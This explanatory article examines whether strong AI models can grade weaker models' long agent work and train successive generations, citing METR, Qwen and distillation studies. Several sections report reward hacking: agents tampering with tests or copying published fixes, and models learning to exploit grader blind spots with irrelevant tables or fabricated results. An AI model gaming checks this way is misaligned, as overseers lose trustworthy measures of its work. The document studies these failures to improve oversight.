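# Using frontier AI models to grade the long work of weaker models, and whether this can train each next generation

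## What problem is the plan meant to solve?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Developers improve agents largely through practice. The agent attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring often takes almost no effort when a programmer could finish the task in an hour, but for a project of several weeks, an expert may need days to judge the work, and a second expert may disagree.

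One proposed solution is to have the strongest available AI model do the scoring. Developers would train the next model on its scores, then use that model to score its own successor, and so on. If this works, scarce human judgement would no longer limit how long a project an agent can learn to carry out. The risk is that it only appears to work, and developers get models that are good at winning the previous model's approval.

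### How an agent learns from grades

This kind of practice is called reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, describe it in a post for the research institute Epoch AI. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, then makes an attempt. One complete attempt, including all the model's actions and its final output, is called a rollout. A grader then returns a score or a verdict. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or another language model working from a list of criteria. An algorithm uses the scores to adjust the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

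Fixing a bug is the standard example. The agent gets a copy of a code repository with some failing tests and edits the code, and then the grader reruns the tests.

The algorithm compares rollouts on the same task and shifts the model towards whatever the passing ones did. Barber and Denain point out that the model learns nothing if every rollout gets the same score. Several of their interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before a task was worth using. Training therefore needs many grades, and each wrong grade either reinforces bad work or discourages good work.

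Even automatic grades can be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, reports that coding agents learned to pass tests through tricks such as looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. Across three variants of a well-known coding benchmark, the share of tasks resolved by such hacks fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the team screened its training tasks for quality and monitored the agents' behavior as they worked.

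### What a time horizon measures

The usual yardstick for how much work an agent can take on comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. In simplified form, with *t* the human working time and *h* the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

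$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve stands at 0.8.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gives Daniel Filan several examples of how long tasks take people. Picking out which of a few files probably holds a password takes seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes a machine-learning engineer around eight hours.

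A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster. The agent succeeds at about half of its attempts across tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

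The choice of tasks in the measurement matters most for the grading problem. Rein said that METR chose software partly because programs can check the results, which is much harder for, say, fiction. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises this choice and quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. A rising horizon on such tasks is good evidence about work that a program can grade, but weaker evidence about other work. METR has since moved to longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

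### Two hours with tests, three weeks without

A two-hour coding task, such as making a program read dates in a second format without breaking the first, can be graded with tests. Someone writes thirty tests once, and after that each rollout takes seconds to grade. The ten-thousandth takes no longer than the first. The tests can miss things. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees remarked that many solutions pass the tests, but some make much better design decisions than others. For a task this small, though, passing is close to what the person wanted.

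Now suppose a company's staff complain that its internal document search fails on long, detailed questions. The company asks an agent to find out why, build something better, and hand over the code with a report on whether the company should switch. A skilled engineer would need about three weeks, or 120 working hours.

Tests can check some parts of this project, such as whether the code runs and whether the new search answers within half a second. There are no tests for the parts that decide whether the project was worth doing: whether the agent found the real cause of the complaints, whether the questions it used for its measurements are like the ones staff need answered, and whether another engineer will be able to maintain the code next year. A task like this is open-ended, meaning that no fixed test or answer key can fully judge the result. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to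 measure AI performance*, observes that goals in real workplaces often shift during the work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

*Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) also describes two practical obstacles. (Garg's company sells training environments, so he has a commercial interest in grading being seen as difficult.) First, the record of a long rollout can be too large for a grading model to take in at once, so the grader needs a way to search it. Second, a log of the agent's actions does not show that they worked, so the grader has to inspect the finished system. Vague instructions are another problem because they allow many good answers, and a grader that compares everything with one reference solution will reject most of them.

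Experts would take a long time to grade this work. If one engineer could judge one attempt at the search project in a working day, which is optimistic, judging 64 attempts would take 512 hours, or about thirteen weeks. That covers only one task, and a training run may need thousands.

### The argument that verification will slow progress

The worry about horizons comes down to five steps.

1. Developers lengthen an agent's time horizon largely by reinforcement learning on tasks near the limit of what it can already do.
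2. That training needs a grade for every rollout, and the grades have to track the real quality of the work.
3. Programs can supply such grades for short, well-specified tasks. As tasks grow from hours to weeks, more of them are open-ended.
4. For open-ended tasks, trustworthy grades come from human experts, who are few and who need more time per grade as the work gets longer.
5. So trustworthy grades become scarcer as tasks lengthen, and the growth of time horizons slows.

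Each of the first four can be disputed. The third is only a tendency. Garg gives the example of recolouring a huge spreadsheet, which might take a person days by hand but an agent only one short script, and a program can check the result. Developers can look for long tasks like this. The first would also matter less if skill gained on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks, but nobody knows how far it does. MIT Technology Review's coverage treats this as the central question about METR's new results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article says reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

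A neighbouring argument often travels with this one, and it concerns computation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets it out in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*: if an agent must do days of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, each unit of computing power buys less feedback. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts numbers on it. A pass/fail grade on a task with success rate *p* carries at most

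$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.14 bits when it succeeds one time in fifty. A rollout on a task of an hour or two may run to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), by Oxford AIGI's own guess, whereas ordinary training on text yields perhaps three bits per token. For month-long projects the essay quotes the writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

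Oxford AIGI acknowledges that these are upper limits. A bit of information about whether a project succeeded may also be far more useful than a bit about the next word in a forum comment. Patel raised the argument to ask why the slowdown it implies had not happened. Goedecke suggests in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that developers may have learned to waste much less computation, and that agents may have improved as much through traits such as persistence as through intelligence.

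The problems raised by the two arguments need different remedies. A better grader can grade the search project more accurately, and can mark the diagnosis, the code and the recommendation separately, which gets more information from one rollout. It cannot shorten the rollout, so using a strong model as the grader mainly addresses the shortage of trustworthy grades.

### The proposed answer

The plan replaces the human experts of step 4 with the strongest model available, and adds three claims.

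6. The strongest existing model can grade open-ended work far more cheaply than experts can, and accurately enough to train on.
7. A model trained on those grades can do longer or better work than the model that graded it.
8. The new model can then grade that longer work accurately enough to train its successor, so the process can repeat.

Each model in such a chain is a generation, and after every round the roles move up one place: the trained model becomes the grader. (The scheme is a relative of iterated distillation, in which developers repeatedly strengthen a model with extra compute, copies or tools and train a successor to match the strengthened system.)

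The Qwen Team describes something close to this. In its account, a grader guides training for a while, until the trained model outgrows it and starts to exploit its weaknesses. Training becomes useful again only after the grader improves. The team also explains why no current method is enough by itself. Tests cost little to run and are fairly hard to game, but they measure only a small part of what people want. Model graders also cost little and capture more, but a model learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review captures what people want and resists gaming, but there is not enough of it. The team's remedy is a system of tests, monitoring and model graders that developers keep rebuilding, which requires much more than using each trained model as the next grader.

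### Catching up and moving ahead

When people talk about strong models "grading weaker models", the goal may be either to bring a weaker model closer to the level of the best existing one or to produce a model better than any that exists. The plan requires producing a better model, but much of the encouraging evidence is about helping weaker models catch up.

The search project shows the difference. Call a weaker model A, the strongest existing model B, and the hoped-for successor C.

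A makes plain mistakes in its attempts at the project. It leaves scanned documents out of the search index, and it reports its success rate on the same questions it used to tune the system. B avoids both mistakes in its own projects and detects them in A's, so it marks those attempts down. After enough training on B's grades, A stops making these mistakes, and its three-week projects come to resemble B's. This improvement is real and takes very little expert time.

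The project also has a subtler trap. The log of past searches is the obvious source of test questions, but it contains few of the long questions that prompted the complaints, because staff gave up asking them when they got nowhere. Suppose B misses this in its own work, and C produces two attempts in training. In one, C uses the log and reports a 40% improvement. In the other, C identifies the gap, collects new questions from staff, and reports an accurate 15%. If B also misses the trap when grading, it gives the first attempt a higher score, and training makes C less likely to do the better work.

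A's success would not have revealed this problem. B could detect the kinds of mistakes A made, so the experiment tested B's grading only where B was already competent. Even if it were repeated with a hundred weaker models and all of them improved, it would not show what B's grades do to a model that has begun to outperform B.

Moving ahead may still be possible. B does not have to discover the gap in the log unaided, because the report on the better attempt describes it, and recognising a good point is often easier than thinking of it. How often this holds for three-week projects has to be measured. The old rule of thumb that checking is easier than doing is less reassuring than it used to be, since the Qwen Team finds that complicated solutions have become easy for coding agents to generate and that reliable checking is now the harder part.

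Actual cases of this kind of borrowing mostly involve developers trying to catch up with a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against rubrics, in effect as the source of reward for reinforcement learning. It also accuses another developer, MiniMax, of extracting Claude's coding and tool-use abilities, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The developer of the best model can't borrow in this way, because it has no better model to turn to. The DeepSeek case is weak evidence even that borrowing helps a developer catch up, since it rests on the accuser's account, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges its 150,000 exchanges too few to have made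 much difference.

Interconnects also gives the best evidence that a student model can surpass its teacher. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of that lead to training Sonnet on material from Opus. But Sonnet's developers also had their own good data and fast iteration, so the case doesn't show that the teacher's verdicts alone would have been enough.

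The plan depends on the answers to two questions. Who grades a three-week project from B or C when no better model exists to find the flaw? And what happens to grading errors over several generations? If B sometimes misreads a report at random, the mistakes partly average out over thousands of rollouts. But a blind spot about search logs is a systematic error that recurs across a whole kind of work, so more grades from B reinforce it. C may learn to build its projects on the log, then grade its successor's work with the same preference.

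## How does one round of grading and training work?

Each round uses a grader to train a new model that could replace it. In the search example, B is the grader and C is the model in training, which may start out as a copy of B. The developers choose tasks, C attempts them, and B inspects the results. The developers then turn B's verdicts into numbers and use those numbers to train C.

### Tasks and rollouts

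The tasks have to be hard enough that C's attempts get different scores. Ordinary bug fixes no longer separate the strongest models' attempts well. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scores 96.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from real code repositories, but 75.3 on NL2Repo, where an agent builds an entire repository from a written description.

At the other extreme, a task that no attempt solves may be broken. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team sorted tasks by solve rate and found a much larger share of bad tasks among those with no successes. Some task descriptions in the data referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests treated a typing error as the expected output.

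Writing long tasks by hand is slow, so developers often work backwards from something that already exists. The Qwen Team started from public repositories and reconstructed a description that someone could have used to build each one. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lets a model explore a software environment without a goal, then has a model write a request that the exploration happened to satisfy. The steps already taken become the reference solution, and an agent replays them to confirm that they work. This can produce a task that the model could not have solved if asked directly. For the search project, the nearest equivalent is a company that replaced its search system last year and has since learned what was wrong with the old system.

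Each rollout produces the finished work and a log of the commands and edits that went into it. The set-up determines how much an agent's earlier choices affect its later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through twenty successive requests on one repository. The test software wiped the conversation after every request, so the agent started the next one with only the code it had left behind.

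### Inspection

B now gets the instructions, the finished work and usually the log. It should work on a copy that the agent could not have tampered with. The BOBA set-up copies only the repository's version history into a fresh container (an isolated software environment), restores the grader's files, and runs hidden tests there.

Where tests are not enough, the grader has to investigate the code. The Qwen Team's grader turns the task description into a checklist of requirements, checks the code against each one, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, and passed programs that looked plausible but didn't work. When the team told the grader to write tests, it tested single functions and gave high marks to repositories that failed to load. It sometimes hid bugs by repairing them before grading, or explained away a failing test. Each new version of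 the prompt addressed one of these problems, until a fifth version with long lists of forbidden commands made the grading worse on most measures. *The Verification Horizon* attributes this to the grading model's inability to follow so many rules coherently.

### From a verdict to a training signal

The developers then have to decide what a mixed verdict is worth. *RepoEviAgent* (2026), which tests agents with questions about code repositories, takes the strict option. Its rubric lists facts that an answer must include and false statements that it must avoid, Claude Opus 4.6 checks them one by one, and the answer passes only if it meets every must-have item. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, give partial credit. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, and *z* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not:

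$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Suppose the developers of the search project give five points for finding the real cause of the complaints, three for realistic test questions and two for maintainable code. An attempt that gets everything right except the cause scores 0.5 under this formula and 0 under the strict rule. Half marks seems generous for fixing the wrong problem, but on a three-week project the strict rule may fail every attempt, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

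Developers commonly train on the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, they throw away the attempts that the grader rejects and train the model to imitate the rest. The Qwen Team had 19,050 usable attempts at building repositories, kept the 9,294 that scored at least 8, and trained a smaller model on them. One frontier model had both written and graded the attempts, so the smaller model was learning from a stronger one's filtered work, like A catching up with B in the search example.

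In reinforcement learning, C makes its own attempts and the algorithm compares them within a group. A widely used version gives attempt *i* the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes attempts with positive values more likely. If B accepts two attempts out of eight, each accepted one gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The rejected attempts therefore matter as well, because C learns to avoid what they did.

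When rejection sampling has plenty of attempts to choose from, its grader can reject good work as long as it lets little bad work through. Reinforcement learning instead needs a grader that ranks attempts correctly and spreads out its scores. *The Verification Horizon* points out that learning nearly stops when a grader marks everything low, even for sound reasons.

### Promotion

After training, C takes over B's grading prompt and tools. This is easy to do, but nothing in the round has trained C to grade. C was rewarded for completing projects, and the plan assumes that judgement improves along with performance.

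Developers can test that assumption where they have an answer key. The Qwen Team gave several models the same grading prompt and a set of finished repositories, withheld the test suites, and compared each model's scores with the test results. The same check would work for the half-second response time in the search project, but not for the diagnosis, which has no withheld test to compare scores with.

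Some self-training schemes do not promote the newly trained model to judge. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout training. This keeps the standard constant, but it also means the judge does not improve along with the model it grades.

### Iterated distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version of this loop before today's agents existed. The method, called Iterated Amplification, is meant for tasks that no person can do or judge unaided. A human expert H works with several copies of a model X, and the paper writes Amplify^H(X) for the combined system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the basic procedure as repeatedly training the model to imitate the human who has access to the model.

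Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of X, and combines their answers into an answer to the whole. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate those decisions, which saves the expert's time.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

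At first X answers at random and the human does all the work. Once X learns to answer the simplest questions, the human can rely on it for those and answer slightly harder ones. X then learns to answer these too. For this to continue, the human and X together have to stay slightly better than X alone.

The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Nobody can take in the whole comparison, but people and models can separately estimate construction costs, forecast ridership, and ask which neighbourhoods each design would serve badly. Each of these questions can be split further. The human decides how to weigh the answers, and because this scheme has no external reward, the standard of a good answer comes only from that judgment. When OpenAI announced the work, Christiano and Amodei said the aim was to let humans supervise indirectly.

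The experiments were much more modest than the goal. X learned five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training had needed tens of millions of solved questions. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real work.

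The grading plan keeps the repetition and the use of a strengthened system to supervise the next model. Using that system to supply a reward was already an option in 2018. The plan drops the decomposition and the human who puts the pieces together. B judges the search project as a whole, and after the first round its standard for a good project comes from a prompt and its own training.

In the 2018 scheme, X improves because a team of copies with a coordinator does better than one copy. Dropping the decomposition removes this reason to expect progress, because a single grader reading a single project has no team. Any advantage it has over the project's author must have another source. However, C learns from scores rather than by imitating B's answers, so it can find an approach that B would never have produced, provided B gives it a high score.

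Developers could restore some decomposition by having one copy of B trace where the test questions came from while another reruns the measurements. The Qwen Team's checklist is a limited version of this. The copies might still miss the trap in the search log, because the log is genuine and the measurements on it are correct. The flaw appears only when someone connects the missing long questions with the complaints that started the project.

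### Where a grader's edge can come from

A grader can have six advantages over the model that did the work: greater ability, more compute, tools, hidden reference information, several attempts to compare, and hindsight.

The grader's most obvious advantage is greater ability. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments, using scores from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The plans gained 18 points on Opus's 100-point scale. When Haiku 4.5 did the grading itself, it soon learned to write plans that exploited weaknesses in the grading, and the best result before that point recovered 39% of the gain. For a small model writing short stories, the figure was 8%. Opus models also judged the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning what they score highly. The texts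 were only about a thousand words long. A grader no longer has the advantage of greater ability when it grades its equal.

Compute is easier to get. A grader can spend longer on each attempt than the agent spent making it, or grade it several times and take a majority vote. Repeated votes help less than they seem to, because the same mistake tends to recur. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If extra votes increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, a smaller share of the accepted work is correct. This happened on the maths problems but not on a set of hard science questions.

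Tools let the grader check what the author only claimed. For example, B can install the new document search and try new questions on it. The author usually has the same tools, but the grader has the advantage of using them on a finished system, with time set aside to look for faults.

Developers can give the grader reference information that they withhold from the author, such as hidden tests, the original repository, or a note on the actual cause of a problem. When the Qwen Team had a judge decide whether the tests for a task matched its description, giving the judge the original fix raised its recall from 79% to 87%, with a small loss of precision. References also help in writing the grading criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a case where a model trained using rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on a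 benchmark of health questions, against 32.0 for rubrics written without them. But a grader with one reference solution may mark down every other good one, as Garg described.

A grader can also compare attempts. If nine attempts at the search project report improvements of about 15% and a tenth reports 40%, the tenth deserves a closer look. In one study in the survey, a model detecting cheating by coding agents improved its score from 0.45 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could compare ten rollouts. It still scored poorly, between 0 and 0.4, on what the study classed as semantic hacks. Comparison also fails when all the attempts share a flaw, which could happen here because the search log is a tempting choice in every attempt.

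B has hindsight because it reads the log after the project is over. It can trace the reported 40% back to the choice of test questions, which the agent made in the first week without knowing where it would lead. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the full record of coding agents' work, similarly notes that this record shows brittle shortcuts, skipped checks and false reports about the final state even when the tests pass.

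### How bad work gets into the accepted set

Even with all six advantages, a grader will make mistakes, and for rejection sampling their effect depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are good. The grader's true acceptance rate *t* is the share of good attempts it accepts, and its false acceptance rate *f* is the share of bad attempts it accepts. Good accepted attempts then make up *pt* of the total and bad accepted attempts (1−*p*)*f*, so

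$$\text{share of accepted work that is good} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The figures below are illustrations for 1,000 attempts, not measurements of any real grader.

| Success rate *p* | True acceptance *t* | False acceptance *f* | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 50 | 190 | 21% |
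| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 40 | about 5 | 89% |

The first two rows use the same grader. Its results look respectable when the agent succeeds three times in ten, but when the agent succeeds one time in twenty, five out of six accepted attempts are bad. Accepting every good attempt barely helps, as the third row shows. For 90% of accepted attempts to be good at this success rate, the grader can accept only about one in every 200 bad attempts.

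The reason is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{good accepted}}{\text{bad accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Whatever the task, passing this grader multiplies the odds that an attempt is good by four. Odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, while odds of 1 to 19 become only 4 to 19. The filter still helps in the second case, since the share of good work rises from 5% to 17%, and a bad attempt may contain plenty worth imitating. But success rates start low on longer projects, so a grader that was good enough for two-hour tasks may not be good enough for three-week ones, even if it is equally accurate on both.

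More attempts don't solve this. Iyengar derives the same ratio and shows that a random pick from the accepted attempts can't be good more often than that. With *p* at 5% and independent attempts, 64 attempts include at least one good one 96% of the time, but a random pick from those that the 80/20 grader accepts is good 17% of the time.

The average quality of a training set can also hide poor results on hard tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mixture of easy and hard tasks with an imperfect checker. Applying its approach here, if half the tasks have a 30% success rate and half have 5%, then 46% of all accepted work is good, but only 17% of the accepted work from the hard tasks, which is the work the developers wanted. The false acceptance rate, *f*, can also change. Gupta and Joshi report a checker whose rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing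 the answers got stronger.

### What errors do in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a wrong acceptance adds to a score that the algorithm compares with others. Let *c* be 1 for good work and 0 for bad, and let the reward be 1 when the grader accepts. Good work then earns *t* on average and bad work *f*, which is the same as

$$\text{expected reward} = f + (t - f)\,c$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the first term, which is the same for every attempt, and leaves *t*−*f*, the gap in average score between good and bad work. The gap is 0.6 for the illustrative grader, with its rates of 80% and 20%, and 1 for a perfect one. The formula for *A* also divides by the spread of the scores, so grading errors shrink the gap more when success is rare. At a 50% success rate, this grader's errors reduce it from 2 standard deviations to 1.2. At a 5% success rate, they reduce it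 from about 4.6 to about 1.4.

If the errors are random, a smaller gap mostly slows learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find this for any positive gap. With a gap of zero the model learns nothing, and with a negative gap training makes it worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped verdicts at random while training a model to write code. The best test score was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30%. These were mostly single runs, and they make the grader look somewhat better than it is. With 50% errors the verdicts are random, but the best score was still 0.781, so most of the 0.892 and 0.869 can't have come from the verdicts.

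The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any bad attempt. Real graders accept some kinds of bad work more often than others, and a model can learn to produce those kinds. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with small models on sums of decimal numbers. They altered a correct checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, still did the arithmetic, and stopped improving at 64% correct, against 86% with the unaltered checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up result, and ended below 1%. Both errors were rare at the start because few answers contained the words, so the checker's initial error rate would have given little warning.

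These were planted errors on short sums. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has studied errors in grading long agent work during training, so we don't know how quickly an agent would find them there. But the direction of the pull follows from the formula, and the search project can illustrate it. Suppose B accepts 80% of good attempts, 60% of bad attempts whose report has an impressive table of results, and 10% of bad attempts without one. If a fifth of the bad attempts have such a table, the overall false acceptance rate is 20%, the same as before.

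Suppose also that 30% of attempts are good, whether or not they include the table. Attempts with the table then get an average reward of 0.66 and those without it get 0.31, so C learns to include the table even though it has nothing to do with quality. Once every report has one, B accepts 60% of all bad work, and the gap between its acceptance rates for good and bad work shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. If 30% of attempts are still good, the share of accepted work that is good falls from 63% to 36%.

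## How well do strong models grade long work, and how much does training on their grades help?

The best evidence on real graders of long coding work comes from the experiment in *The Verification Horizon* that compares graders' scores with results on withheld tests. The Qwen Team had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6, write repositories for the 104 tasks in NL2Repo. For each task, the team kept up to four attempts, chosen for their widely different test scores.

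### Ranking and filtering repositories

The simplest measure is how often a grader gives its highest score to the attempt that does best on the tests. Picking at random among four attempts would succeed about a quarter of the time. Kendall's τ (tau) measures the whole ranking. For every two attempts at the same task with different test scores, the grader gets 1 for ranking them in the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for scoring them the same, and τ is the average. The table also gives the average loss, which is the gap in test score between the best attempt available and the one the grader picked. The last column shows how well attempts the grader marked 8 or higher did on the tests. The grading prompt defines 8 or higher as passing quality.

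| Grader | Picks the best attempt | Kendall's τ | Average loss | Test score of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.579 | 0.052 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.553 | 0.054 | 0.595 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.493 | 0.080 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.420 | 0.087 | 0.611 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.579 means that Opus 4.7 put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 104 tasks, luck can shift the percentages by four or five points, so the ranking of graders with similar scores is uncertain. Qwen 3.7 Plus also varied by about ten points between runs, while Opus 4.7 was the most stable of the four.

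Grading during training would probably be harder for these models than this test was. Reinforcement learning compares attempts by a single model, which may differ only slightly, whereas the team picked attempts of very different quality. Opus 4.7 was also grading its own predecessor and five other models that were probably weaker than it, so its 70.4% is a result for B grading A, in the search project's terms.

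The last column shows that work the graders accepted scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on the hidden tests, whichever model did the grading. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst at ranking but came second on this measure, so a grader that ranks well isn't necessarily a better filter. Opus 4.7's advantage was accepting more attempts than DeepSeek, 139 against 118, at about the same quality. Keeping only the attempts that Opus 4.7 scored 10 raised the average test result to 0.721 but left just 30 attempts.

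### Revising the grader's instructions

Most revisions to the grading prompt addressed faults described earlier. The team measured their effect with a Qwen Plus model as the grader. The grader picked the best attempt 57.9% of the time with version 1, which instructed it to run tests. Version 2 added checks of the whole program and raised the figure to 63.9%.

Version 3 ruled out repairs and excuses. It also told the grader not to rely on tests that came with the repository, because a model in training could raise its marks by including easy ones. The share of best picks fell to 62.4%, although τ rose slightly. The grader had also been reading large parts of the code when it needed only the entry points and the descriptions of each function's inputs and outputs. Version 4 cut this reading, which raised the share to 67.4%. With Version 5, which had long lists of forbidden commands, the share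 fell to 59.6%.

These gains are less certain than they look. In the later comparison of graders, what appears to be the same model scored 62.6% with the version 4 prompt. The average loss was 0.086 with version 1 and 0.089 with version 4, so the grader found the best attempt more often with version 4 but chose worse attempts when it missed. The paper also says version 4 filters best at a threshold of 9, but its table shows a higher test score for version 1 at that threshold (0.725 against 0.624), based on a few dozen attempts. The steady rise in τ from 0.379 to 0.473 is better evidence that the revisions helped.

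A grader can also rank models much as people do and still judge single attempts poorly, which matters because training depends on the individual verdicts. In a separate experiment, the team had two Qwen models grade web pages against checklists of about 26 items. The graders' rankings of eight competing models correlated with human rankings at 0.81 or 0.905, but when comparing two pages, the graders agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Those low figures suggest that ties counted as a third possible outcome, in which case the graders did only slightly better than guessing.

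### Separating imitation from grading

The team used a rejection-sampling experiment to test how much such grades help in training. An in-house frontier model wrote and graded repositories for the smaller Qwen 3.6 Turbo to imitate. To isolate the effect of the grades, the team compared training on repositories that the grader had accepted with training on a random sample of the same size. Before training, Turbo scored 11.41 on a benchmark that the paper does not name. The table shows its scores at successive points in training.

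| Training set | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | 426 or 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Accepted by the grader | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All usable attempts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Training Turbo to imitate a random sample of a stronger model's work raised its score by 10.20 points, and choosing the sample by grade added another 1.91. The grades therefore accounted for about 16% of the combined gain. Training on all the work, without any grades, gave the highest score in the table.

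Even the 1.91-point difference could be luck, because it comes from a single checkpoint and scores moved by more than that between checkpoints. On the full set, Turbo's score fell by 1.99 points between two checkpoints and then rose by 3.60. Training on the accepted set gave a lower score than training on the random set after 150 steps, but a score 1.21 points higher after 300.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate how much the grades helped. The grader accepted about 49% of the attempts, so roughly half of the random sample would have passed too. Comparing accepted with rejected work would probably have shown a larger difference, about 3.7 points if the benefit grows in proportion to the share of accepted work.

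The team argues that grading helps most when there are few attempts to choose from. Training on the accepted set did take fewer steps than training on the full one, but the developers first had to generate all 19,050 attempts and pay for grading before discarding half. Each attempt at a three-week project would cost far more to produce, and throwing away half of the usable ones makes little sense if keeping them all gives a better model.

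The experiment also differs from the grading plan because the frontier model judged only its own work and never saw Turbo's attempts. We don't know how accurate those grades were, because the paper does not identify the in-house model as one of the four graders it checked against the tests. That check was possible only because NL2Repo comes with unit tests, and developers who have such tests can train on them directly.

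In the team's web page experiment, a grader operated each page in a browser and chose the best of four attempts. Training on its choices raised a Qwen model's score on a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The paper gives no result for training on a random attempt out of the four, so some of the six-point gain may have come from more training examples rather than from the grader's choices.

### When verdicts add more

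Discarding work that gets low grades may also be a poor way to use the grades. *The Verification Horizon* describes another experiment, which used 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant. A model read each engineer's reply and labelled the assistant's preceding work as approved, neutral or rejected. A reply such as "No, revert it" counted as a rejection. The team then trained a model on the records in several ways.

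Imitating everything equally gave an average of 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Leaving out the rejected stretches lowered the average to 37.2%, presumably because they contained a lot of useful code and reasoning. Keeping them but giving them slightly less weight than the rest raised the average to 44.4%.

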